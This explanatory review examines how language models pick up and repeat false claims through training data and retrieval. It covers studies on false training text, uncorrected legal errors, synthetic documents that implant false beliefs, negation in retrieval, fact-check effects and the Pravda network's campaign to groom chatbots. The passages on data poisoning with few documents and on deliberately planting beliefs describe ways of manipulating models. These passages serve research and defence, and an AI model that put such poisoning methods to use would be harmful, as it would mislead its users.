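Correct answers and associated errors resemble each other partly by definition, because an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name about as strongly as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues therefore also corrupted the numbers stored at the name and at the last word, which they had not used in the sorting. Correct answers and associated errors again responded alike. The evidence for a link to frequency is weaker, because they estimated how often each subject appeared in training from Wikipedia page views and didn't count how often it appeared together with the false answer.

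Cheang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Ni and colleagues, who could separate right from wrong answers fairly well by co-occurrence and confidence. The difference probably comes from the mix of errors. Most of Llama's errors in Cheang and colleagues' test were unassociated, and detectors catch those well. A test that pools every kind of error can therefore make a detector look reliable even if it misses nearly all associated errors, the false but familiar links. Associated errors are also more common for well-known subjects, making up about 29% of errors (14 of every 48) for the most popular subjects and about 1% for the least popular.

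### When does training favour the truth?

The errors discussed so far came from true text or from text whose contents nobody controlled. The filter story is a harder case because some of the training text is false. If a true statement and a false one appear equally often, does anything in training favour the true one?

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the errors were scattered and unpredictable from the problem. In another, they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem.

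Researchers usually measure a model's preference for the correct answer by checking whether it gives that answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased. Suppose that in the training text, "7 × 8" is followed by 56 half the time and by a random choice from five wrong numbers the other half. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives 56 a probability of 50% and each wrong number 10%. The correct answer is then five times as likely as any single wrong one, although the model puts half of its probability on wrong answers.

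Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)]

In the example, the baseline is 0.5/(0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%. It stays at 50% no matter how many forms the error takes, because half of the solutions to each problem are correct. Only a share above 50% shows that training favoured the truth more than its frequency alone would explain.

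| Parameters | Share against scattered errors | Share against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

An 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer against scattered errors, and 59.4% on a second set of problems. The usual comparison would have made the first result look far more impressive, because the model preferred the correct solution to the actual error in 87.4% of pairs.

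The figures for the smallest models are low because these models spread probability over answers absent from their training text, so the figures don't show a preference for falsehood. Even when Krestnikov trained the smallest size on related problems without any errors, the correct answer received only 64.1%. The figures for the consistent rule are slightly below 50% largely because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

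Training therefore gave the truth a modest advantage over scattered errors but none over these consistent ones. Truth had no advantage over consistent errors in ordinary prose either. Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of true and altered text, the models preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs.

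The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. Training weakened this rule, with the truth at 55.6%. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this, so it is unclear which consistent falsehoods training can weaken.

#### Two experiments that did not support the explanation

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A model that predicts text well has in effect found a short description of it. One correct rule covers thousands of solutions, while scattered errors have to be memorised one by one, so training might favour the truth because it takes less space to store. A consistent false rule would take just as little space, so compression would give the truth no advantage over it.

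Krestnikov ran two experiments to test the idea and later withdrew both as evidence for it. The first increased the number of false rules per type of problem from one to ten. When the number went from one to two, the model preferred the correct answer in 79% of pairs in the usual comparison, up from 47%, but the correct answer's share of probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The extra rules had only split the probability given to false answers among more of them.

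The second experiment used a single false rule that required the model to store a table of numbers, which grew from one number to 64. As the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against only the error in the text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every error the table could have produced. A model that hadn't learned the table spread its probability over the possible errors, which looked like a preference for the truth on the narrower measure. Compression may still play a part, but neither experiment shows that it does.

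Predictability fits the results better. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was about 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against errors that followed a consistent rule. When the choice of error depended on a digit in the problem, which the model could learn to use, the share fell to 43% to 45%. Even then, the correct answer remained more likely than the particular error in the text. The lower share might reflect a general loss of confidence rather than a move towards the falsehood, but Krestnikov's saved data can't separate the two.

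A model can still give the correct answer when the errors in its training text are scattered, even if training gives the truth no advantage. If it puts 50% on the correct answer and 10% on each of five errors, it will usually give the correct one when it picks the most likely answer. Krestnikov's largest models in the main experiment solved 52.8% of new problems after training on scattered errors, but only 35.5% after training on a consistent false rule. Copied articles repeat the same mistake, so eight articles that blame company X's filter for rashes are much more like a consistent false rule than like eight unrelated mistakes.

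The comparison is limited because Krestnikov's models were far smaller than those behind public chatbots and were trained mostly on isolated mathematical problems. A large model whose training text includes the filter story has also been trained on text about skin, detergents and the reliability of customer complaints, some of which may give evidence against the story.

### How much false text does it take?

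With equal amounts of true and consistently false training text, the false solutions did about as well as the true ones. Krestnikov also varied the proportions. When 60% of the solutions followed the consistent false rule, the models gave the false solution a higher probability than the true one in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, this rose to 90%. These percentages don't measure how often a model would give the false answer.

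Scattered errors were much less effective. The table shows the correct answer's share at 86 million parameters as the number of random errors per correct solution increased. The baseline is the share a model would reach by copying the frequencies in the text.

| Random errors per correct solution | Baseline | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

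More false text still reduced the truth's share, but the truth stayed above its baseline even when errors outnumbered it four to one.

Krestnikov's models learned everything from the mixed text, but a developer who updates an existing model starts with one that has already learned many facts. Churina and colleagues (2025) studied this situation by adding controlled amounts of confidently stated falsehoods during continued training. They reported that even small amounts could shift how models internally represented well-established facts. This shift is weaker evidence than a false answer, but it suggests that earlier training doesn't fully protect a model.

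These experiments vary the share of false text, but the absolute number of documents might matter more. In work on data poisoning, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stayed nearly constant as models and their training sets grew.

That result may not carry over to ordinary false claims. A hidden behaviour usually depends on an unusual trigger phrase, and hardly any other text affects how the model responds to it. In the overshadowing experiments and in Krestnikov's, true statements competed with the more common or false ones, and the ratio between them mattered. A made-up term such as "vegetative electron microscopy" is closer to the trigger phrase than a false claim about a famous person, which competes with a great deal of other text.

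Extra copies also don't always add much. In one simulated news stream, it made little difference whether a model learned a lie from every copy or only once. Krestnikov's ratios describe thousands of problems that follow the same false rule, but reprints of one story about one filter give a model far less to generalise from.

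## What happens when a claim has been debunked?

Suppose a fact-checking site investigates the rash story, shows that it is false, and publishes an article headed "Company X's water filter does not cause rashes". The story has now been debunked, but the article also puts "company X", "filter" and "rashes" together again.

The two effects can work against each other. In the earlier example, eight of ten training passages that began "Company X's filter" continued with "causes rashes". If ten fact-checks add ten passages that continue with "does not cause rashes", a model that matches the frequencies lowers the probability of the false continuation from 80% to 40% (8 of 20). But the number of passages that mention the filter and rashes together rises from 8 to 18, so a model that relies on co-occurrence would link the two more strongly.

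In retrieval, a fact-check has a more obvious benefit, because a search can find it and place it in the prompt.

### Corrections that never reach the training text

A correction can't help in training if the training text doesn't include it. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched public datasets for errors that an official body had already corrected. In a collection of EU laws, 1,989 of the 2,082 errors the search could check (95.5%) still had their original wording. In one French text, the minimum period for keeping records is still one year, although it was corrected to two. Of 100 errors drawn at random, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the law.

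Other sites rarely correct their copies either. Gracia also looked for errors in internet standards and found 60 that web pages still reproduced after someone had reported them. Only two of the 60 errors also had their corrected text on a page collected after the report.

Scientific journals often correct the record by retracting, or withdrawing, a paper. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Retracted papers don't necessarily contain false claims. The retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%, and a plagiarised result can be correct.

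An AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying in this study, and several accuracy checks failed at first. The main legal figure depends on a search rule that Gracia changed after one of these failures, though the new rule then got all 30 test cases right.

Web-trained language models often fail to identify retracted articles. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. In 82% of cases, GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. Gemma 3 27B did so in 84% of cases and DeepSeek R1 72B in 88%. When a model did identify a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason.

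When the models saw only titles and abstracts, they wrongly called 28 of 34,070 sound articles retracted. An answer of "retracted" is therefore strong evidence, but "not retracted" is very little evidence that a paper is sound. GPT OSS answers "not retracted" for nearly 100% of sound papers and 82% of retracted ones, so by Bayes' rule that answer multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by only about 1/0.82, or 1.2. These models worked offline, and a chatbot that can search the web could find the retraction if it looked.

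Gracia asked five models, without search, 59 questions each about the corrected laws. In 57% of the 295 answers, the model gave neither version. Of the 127 answers that gave one of the versions, 45% gave the uncorrected one. All five models answered that a safety test for food packaging was optional, as in the original text, although the correction makes it compulsory. Only one answer stated that the model did not know.

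Even so, the uncorrected laws may not have caused these mistakes. Gracia expected training on the legal collection to strengthen a model's preference for the uncorrected wording by at least five percentage points, but the model preferred that wording in 54.6% of pairs before the training and 53.0% after it.

### Training on text marked as false

Even if a correction reaches the training text, the model still has to learn from it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Believe It or Not* by training a model on documents that opened with a warning that they were false.

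In their basic method, the researchers further trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model that already answers questions, on 40,000 AI-written documents supporting one false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents imitated news articles, textbooks and academic papers and averaged about 500 tokens (words or word fragments). The 24 false claims ranged from plausible ones, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air, to egregious ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Without warnings, this training usually made the model accept the plausible claims, typically after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

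The researchers then added different notices and measured whether the model's answers still agreed with the claim.

| Notice in the training text | Plausible claims | Egregious claims |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence: this synthetic document is meant to make models believe something false | Little or no reduction | Belief falls |
| The same sentence, plus a summary that points out which parts are false | Little or no reduction | Belief falls |
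| A line calling it a fake document from "Makebelievistan" | No reduction | Belief falls |
| A warning inside training conversations instead of documents | No reduction | Belief falls |
| An instruction at the top of each document to pretend the claim is true | Belief falls when the model compares the true and false accounts | Belief disappears |
| An instruction before each training conversation to pretend the claim is true | Belief disappears | Belief disappears |

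So a plain warning worked mainly when the model's earlier training already contradicted the claim. The rash story would fall among the plausible claims, because nothing in a model's earlier training would contradict the idea that a filter could irritate someone's skin.

The warnings failed even though the models could understand them. When Slocum and colleagues asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models noticed the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false. Either they don't make this judgement during training, or they make it and absorb the claim anyway. This is probably because training rewards the model for predicting every word of a document, and a one-sentence warning is only a small part of 500 tokens that otherwise state the claim as fact.

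When Slocum and colleagues removed the instruction to pretend before testing, the model went back to answering truthfully. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

Correcting the model after training also had limited success. When the researchers told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, its belief fell only slightly. In another test, a second model argued against each false claim over four turns of conversation. The trained model kept most of the false claims but dropped some of the egregious ones.

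The documents Slocum and colleagues tested differ from a fact-check because they argue for the claim at length beneath a short warning, while a fact-check argues against it throughout. They are much closer to a retracted paper with a notice on its first page, or an old news story with an editor's note on top. They also numbered 40,000 for one claim, far more than the eight articles about a filter that a model might read among billions of pages.

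Another approach is to train the model to answer with the correction. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes mixing a small number of false claims, each paired with a fact-checker's correction, into later training. This would train the model to reject these claims, whereas Slocum and colleagues' training had the model state the false claim. According to the paper, too few examples would have no effect and too many could teach the model to produce misinformation. Corrections about health wouldn't protect against political falsehoods, or corrections in English against falsehoods in other languages.

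### Why a search for a claim also finds its denial

A retriever compares texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The embeddings of "the filter causes rashes" and "the filter does not cause rashes" tend to be similar because the two sentences share a subject and most of their words.

The problem is easier to see in a simplified embedding with two numbers, the first for the topic and the second for whether the text affirms or denies the claim. If the article is (1, 0.1) and the fact-check is (1, −0.1), the cosine of the angle between them is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), or 0.98. The question "Does the filter cause rashes?" neither affirms nor denies the claim, so it is (1, 0). It is equally similar to both texts, with a cosine of 0.995. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the topic usually dominates in the same way.

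*NevIR* (2023), an early benchmark for this problem, found that most kinds of retriever did worse than random ordering when the right document depended on a negation. Only cross-encoders, slower models that read the query and a document together, did better than chance, and only slightly. Newer systems do better, but *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) found reasonable performance only in cross-encoders and in language models that re-rank a whole list of results.

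*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark, measures the effect on a much larger scale. The researchers had a language model edit documents so that each supported the opposite of one of its original claims, which produced about 63,000 pairs. For example, a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" was changed to say that it "often remains elevated". One human rater judged the negated claim a genuine contradiction in 90% of a sample of 120, and a second rater did so in 78%.

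The cleanest comparison is between documents and edited versions with less than 2% of the text changed. Two embedding-based retrievers, Qwen3 and Jina, scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of these pairs, where 50% would mean no preference. BM25, an older method that counts matching words, did so in 84%. Its formula doesn't account for meaning, so it probably scored the edited versions lower because the edits removed a word that appears in the query or made the document slightly longer, not because it recognised a denial.

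When someone asks whether the filter causes rashes, the model should receive both the claim and the denial, so a near-tie is useful. In the earlier example, articles blaming the filter filled all five slots, partly because the laboratory's heading about irritants didn't match the question. The fact-check repeats the claim's wording, so it might score as highly as the eight articles. If the order of those nine pages is effectively random, the fact-check has a 5/9 (56%) chance of filling one of the five slots, or an 89% chance if there are eight slots. Repeating the claim adds to co-occurrence in training, but it also makes the correction easy to find.

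Similarity becomes a problem when a system must retrieve only the evidence against a claim. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) tested such searches on medical literature. A search would score 1 if a contradicting passage always came first. The basic version scored 0.109. Adding a simple filter for negation raised this to 0.766 with embeddings and 0.750 with BM25. A more elaborate version that used a formula to penalise passages scored only 0.023.

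### Choosing between the claim and the correction

A model that finds a correction must also recognise that it replaces the original. Gracia showed the five models the published and corrected versions of the same 59 legal passages and asked which version applied. When the versions were unlabelled, the models chose the corrected one 53% of the time. The four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second.

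When each passage was dated and labeled as the original or the correction, the models chose the corrected version 93% of the time. The four larger models chose it in 99% to 100% of cases, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, in 65%. The labels made the task easy, but fact-checkers usually make their corrections easy to identify too, by stating which claim they are correcting.

A label in the prompt therefore worked much better than Slocum and colleagues' warnings did in training. The tasks aren't equivalent, since Gracia asked the models directly which text was correct and never tested labels in training data. Still, a model can apply a notice in its prompt to the question it is answering, whereas ordinary training doesn't require it to apply the notices it is trained on.

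Users asking ordinary questions don't tell the model to pick the valid document, and web pages that disagree are seldom labelled. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 contested questions along with conflicting web pages. They split each answer into single statements and checked every statement against every page. About half of the statements were supported by at least one page and contradicted by at least one other. These statements ignored the disagreement, since one that acknowledged it would have counted as supported by both sides. Instructing the models to write a balanced answer changed the share by about two percentage points at most.

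Liu and colleagues also measured how unevenly pages were split on contested statements. For GPT-5.4-Mini, their figures imply that, on average, at most about 28% of the pages addressing a contested statement contradicted it, so the model's answers tended to agree with the majority. A single fact-check among eight articles would be in the minority, though a debunked claim is easier to settle than contested questions such as whether cats understand human emotions.

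### Chatbot answers before and after a fact-check

Most experiments supply the correction, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, studied real corrections as they were published. In February 2026, it began asking models neutrally worded questions about a claim just before it published an article on that claim, then repeating the questions afterwards. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5, all through their APIs.

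Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after. Several entries on its list cover more than one model. Most of the errors involved pictures or video. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated an AI-generated image of a broken aircraft window as real.

Every model that had been wrong about the aircraft window answered correctly once the fact-check was out. Grok had also accepted a fake picture of burning ambulances, and a Gemini model had accepted a false report that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in Parliament. Both models later rejected these claims and cited Full Fact's articles. But five of the six errors after publication were repeats of earlier ones. Two Gemini models still accepted a fake Artemis II picture of Earth, while another Gemini model and Grok used the fact-check to reject it.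 The one new error came from Grok, which withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its results. It also had no comparison group of claims it hadn't fact-checked. Other news outlets may have corrected some of the claims during the same days, and a model can give a different answer to the same question by chance. The answers that cite Full Fact are better evidence that its articles changed the models' answers.

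The companies disputed how well the test represents their products. OpenAI pointed out that the programming interface differs from the ChatGPT that consumers use, and that links to social media posts are not the same as the underlying images. Google called the Gemini models out of date and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims. However, Google ran this check after Full Fact contacted it, so the result doesn't show how the website would have responded before the fact-checks existed. Public chatbots also did fairly well in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), where they mostly debunked the propaganda, although AI summaries above search results did worse.

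### Does debunking backfire?

One argument against publishing fact-checks is that every fact-check that repeats a claim adds to the volume of coverage. If models respond to that volume, a fact-checker who wants to protect a company might do better to stay silent.

Researchers could test this by training three copies of a model on the same text. The first would also get the eight false articles, the second those articles plus ten fact-checks, and the third those articles plus ten pages that mention the filter and rashes without taking a side. Debunking would have backfired if the second copy accepted the false claim more often than the first. The third would show how much of the effect comes from mentioning the filter and rashes together. A test of retrieval would put the same sets of pages in the prompt.

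Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Full Fact ran that comparison, but both provide some of the evidence. Slocum and colleagues found that training a model on documents with warnings still made it more likely to accept plausible claims. This suggests that a publisher who reprints a false story in full under a notice could do harm if the page ends up in training data. The finding isn't evidence against fact-checks that argue for the truth.

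They also found that training made the model bring up the subject of a claim more often, even in loosely related conversations. When they told the model that it had recently learned something false and asked what it was, it sometimes named the subject, but it did so about as often when they said the information was true. A model can therefore mention a subject more often without becoming more likely to treat the claim as true, and fact-checks could plausibly have the same effect. Company X might not want a chatbot to mention the rash story whenever someone asks about filters, even if it always adds that the story is false.

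The available evidence suggests that fact-checks do not backfire in retrieval. Full Fact's list of later errors contains no case in which a model rejected a claim before the fact-check and accepted it afterwards. A fact-check should also help because the prompt has a limited number of slots, and a fact-check that gets in often replaces another copy of the false story. Training has no such limit on the number of pages about the filter.

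A fact-check could still mislead a model if the denial is far from the claim. Many RAG systems divide long pages into passages and retrieve only the best matches. If an article opens with "Company X's filter causes rashes, according to posts shared thousands of times" and the verdict comes four paragraphs later, the model might receive the opening without the verdict. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim would avoid this.

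## Do false claims win because there are many of them, or because little else exists?

Eight articles about company X's filter outnumbered the corrections, but a single article might have misled a chatbot just as well if nobody had published a correction. Researchers who study propaganda disagree about which situation better explains why chatbots repeat false claims planted online. Some attribute it to flooding, where mass publication changes what models learn in training or what searches return. Others attribute it to data voids, where a few pages are enough because nothing reliable competes with them.

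### What each account predicts

In *Data Voids* (2018), Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing and danah boyd of Microsoft Research and the institute Data & Society define data voids as searches where the available data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Most voids do no harm until a news event or an unfamiliar phrase makes many people search for the same words.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, set out the five types that Golebiewski and boyd identified in search engines.

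| Type | How the void arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for an event before reliable reports exist | After the 2017 shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, pages blamed left-wing groups before officials had released information |
| Strategic new terms | Someone coins a phrase, publishes pages about it and urges people to look it up | "Crisis actors", a phrase that conspiracy theorists promoted after mass shootings |
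| Outdated terms | Reliable publishers drop a term that people still search for | "Social justice", where hostile writers replaced activists and institutions |
| Fragmented concepts | Different words for one subject lead to different pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" in 2018 |
| Problematic queries | Reliable publishers have not addressed a loaded question | "Did the Holocaust happen?" |

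A void is easy to fill because it has no reliable pages to dilute the false ones. If *f* pages make a false claim and *t* reliable pages contradict it, the false share is *f*/(*f* + *t*). Suppose the web has 5,000 reliable pages on whether tap water is safe. Someone who publishes 1,000 false ones supplies 1,000 of 6,000, or 17%, and would need 5,000 to reach half. If no reliable page mentions company X's filter, one false page is 100% of the coverage, and publishing another 999 doesn't change that share.

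| | Flooding account | Data-void account |
|---|---|---|
| Well-covered topic | Enough false pages produce false answers | False answers are rare, even with many false pages |
| Obscure topic | False answers increase with the number of planted pages | One page can be enough, and more add little |

Both explanations are consistent with false answers on obscure topics, so well-covered topics make the better test. A single publisher can also fit both, because a network that puts out millions of articles on every subject will happen to publish a page or two on many topics that little else covers.

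### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the most closely studied case because it publishes so much. In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, describes about 150 news sites run from Moscow that together publish tens of thousands of articles a week. According to Gizmodo, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It only republishes and translates material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so those millions of articles come from far fewer sources.

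The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded in February 2025 that the network probably aimed mainly to influence AI systems rather than human readers, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming" (reported in Meduza, 2025). John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

NewsGuard tested whether this was working in an audit of ten leading chatbots, published in March 2025. It put 15 false claims that the network had spread to each chatbot in three versions (innocent, leading and malign), which gave 450 responses. The AI Incident Database records that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of responses (151), debunked it in 48.22% (217) and gave no answer in 18.22% (82). NewsGuard presented these results as confirmation of Dougan's promise.

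The audit shows that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims, but it can't show that the number of articles was the reason. Testing that would require a comparison with similar claims that the network had published only once or twice. For a rough comparison, NewsGuard found in July 2024 that ten chatbots repeated claims from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, in 31.75% of answers. That operation used fake local news sites such as the "Boston Times". The rates for the two operations are nearly equal, which suggests that Pravda's enormous output may not have been the reason chatbots repeated its claims, although the chatbots had changed in the meantime.

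Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, compared the two accounts directly. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, asking each chatbot every question four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited one of the network's sites.

The questions came in three groups. General questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, covered famous claims that journalists had already debunked. Specific questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, covered details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The rest came from NewsGuard's report. The rates below are calculated from the published counts, with 32 answers per question.

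| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| 3 general | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 specific | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The data-void account predicts this. If flooding alone had pushed the network's pages into search results, some should have appeared in searches about the famous claims too.

The evidence is weaker than the totals suggest because the general group had only three questions. Alyukov and colleagues also explain in an appendix that the chatbots chose whether to search the web. A chatbot may have answered the familiar questions from stored knowledge and so had no search results to cite.

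Citations also don't explain most of the false answers. Judging by its rate of 13.5% in both cities, Gemini gave 14 of the 21, yet it never cited Pravda. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other 17 may have relied on other websites, on training or on nothing. Alyukov and colleagues concede that the models may have made these answers up, though several chatbots made the same mistakes on the same questions, which would be unlikely if each had invented its answer.

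### Why one audit found 33% and the other 5%

The claims themselves account for only part of the gap. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard. Even if all 21 false answers had been to those five, the rate of false answers to them would have been 21/160, or 13%.

The wording of the questions probably accounts for more. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbots to begin with "yes" or "no". Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malign. A question that begins "Why did Zelensky ban" presupposes the claim and prompts the chatbot to explain it.

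*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an October 2025 study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, measured how the wording of questions affects which sources chatbots cite. It collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased questions and 24% for malicious ones, which demanded material to support a fixed view. If wording had the same proportional effect on NewsGuard's results, neutral questions alone would have produced false answers about 20% of the time instead of 33%. This estimate is crude because a chatbot can cite a source without repeating its claims.

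Differences in scoring also affect the results. NewsGuard had a separate category for answers that neither repeated nor debunked a claim, while Alyukov and colleagues counted every answer as either supporting the claim or not. About ten of their "not supporting" answers presented Pravda's story as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting those as supporting would raise the rate from 5% to about 7%.

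The timing may also have improved the chatbots' results. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test a month after NewsGuard's audit had drawn wide attention to the network. When NewsGuard repeated its test in May, some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites. Companies may have started blocking the sites between NewsGuard's two tests.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its audit's full set of prompts or scoring rules, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also argue that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They warn that exaggerating the threat helps the Kremlin, whose propagandists like to overstate their influence.

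Sadeghi's article makes NewsGuard's case, but it came out four months before the Alyukov paper and so isn't a direct reply to it. Sadeghi accepts that data voids matter. Reporters covered the Bucha massacre in many languages, and every chatbot except DeepSeek, which gave China's official position, identified it as a Russian atrocity. Several chatbots failed on Russian state media's false claim that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in Ukraine. Before that story, the name had led only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, had made a similar argument in October 2024 in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

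But Sadeghi also argues that blocking Pravda's sites won't solve the problem. In the May test, chatbots that had stopped citing Pravda still repeated Russian claims from other unreliable sites. Sadeghi concludes that the problem is "the saturation of the narrative", and that once dozens of sites carry a falsehood, AI systems will almost inevitably repeat it.

The first half of this argument is a good objection to counting citations of Pravda, because other sites carry the same stories and a chatbot that cites one of those doesn't add to the count. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors using the network's pages as references. In *SWARM* (2026), a collection of search results that people checked for Russian propaganda, a blocklist of propaganda sites missed 251 documents that supported the Kremlin's narratives, and 69% of those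 were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites.

The claim that saturation makes repetition almost inevitable is much weaker, because Sadeghi's own example contradicts it. The Kremlin's denials of the Bucha massacre spread widely, but the chatbots still rejected them. NewsGuard also sells AI companies a service that supplies debunked claims and lists of propaganda sites, so it benefits commercially if the threat seems serious. That doesn't make its counts wrong, but it is a reason to want the prompts published.

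### Has the flood reached the training data?

The audits mostly test retrieval, where the prompt can include a reliable page that contradicts the false ones. Flooding the web with false pages might still work through training, where no such page appears alongside them.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for articles from the Pravda network. It found 37 English-language articles in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The network helps crawlers by giving them a directory of its pages. Yet 40,000 pages would be only about one in 50,000 pages in a single monthly Common Crawl release.

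DFRLab also tested what a model had memorised. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that hasn't been trained to chat, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue the text. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from "Reliable Russian News", part of another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

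So having many pages from one site didn't guarantee that the model learned any of them, but repeated copies of one article may have helped the model memorise it. Other explanations are possible, since Meta filtered its training data and RT's article may have appeared on other sites. A model that can recite an article when given its first sentence doesn't necessarily treat the article's claims as true. The test couldn't cover Pravda, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training text ended in December 2023.

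DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the 40,000 pages will "almost certainly skew" later models. It bases this prediction partly on Souly and colleagues' data-poisoning result, which may not carry over to ordinary false claims. Technical accidents can also keep large volumes of text out of Common Crawl's archive. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive holds empty versions of them.

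### Later audits

The ISD study doesn't clearly support either account. The chatbots it tested cited Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of answers, but only two links in the whole study led to Pravda, the most prolific network. If volume determined what chatbots cite, Pravda should have appeared more often. But the topics weren't obscure either. Newspapers have written about Ukraine's military recruitment for years, yet chatbots asked about it cited Russian state-attributed sources nearly a quarter of the time.

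ISD suggests that voids might explain the differences between topics. The malicious questions point to a narrower kind of void. One was a request, framed as a journalist's, for examples of Ukraine grabbing men off the street to conscript them. The subject has plenty of coverage, but a search for that description favours pages with similar wording. Not every state-attributed page is false, so the 18% isn't an error rate. A broader definition of what to count gives a higher figure. Siskind (2026), in *AI-Amplified Narratives*, counted propaganda aligned with the interests of America's adversaries and found that major AI platforms cited it "most of the time" when asked about international conflicts.

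In the most recent audit, NPR (the American public broadcaster) and NewsGuard compared chatbots with ordinary search engines on 15 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. Huo reported that they wrote a neutral and a leading question for each narrative and collected answers in mid-July 2026. Six chatbots debunked the narratives in about three quarters of their 180 answers. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots completely failed to challenge the narrative in 12 answers, or 7%. Four search engines failed in 18 of 120 searches, or 15%. NPR counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically.

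The failure rate in these results also depends heavily on how answers are scored. For the same 180 answers, it is 7% if only complete failures count and about 25% if muddled answers count too. Headlines based on these two figures could look as contradictory as those from 2025.

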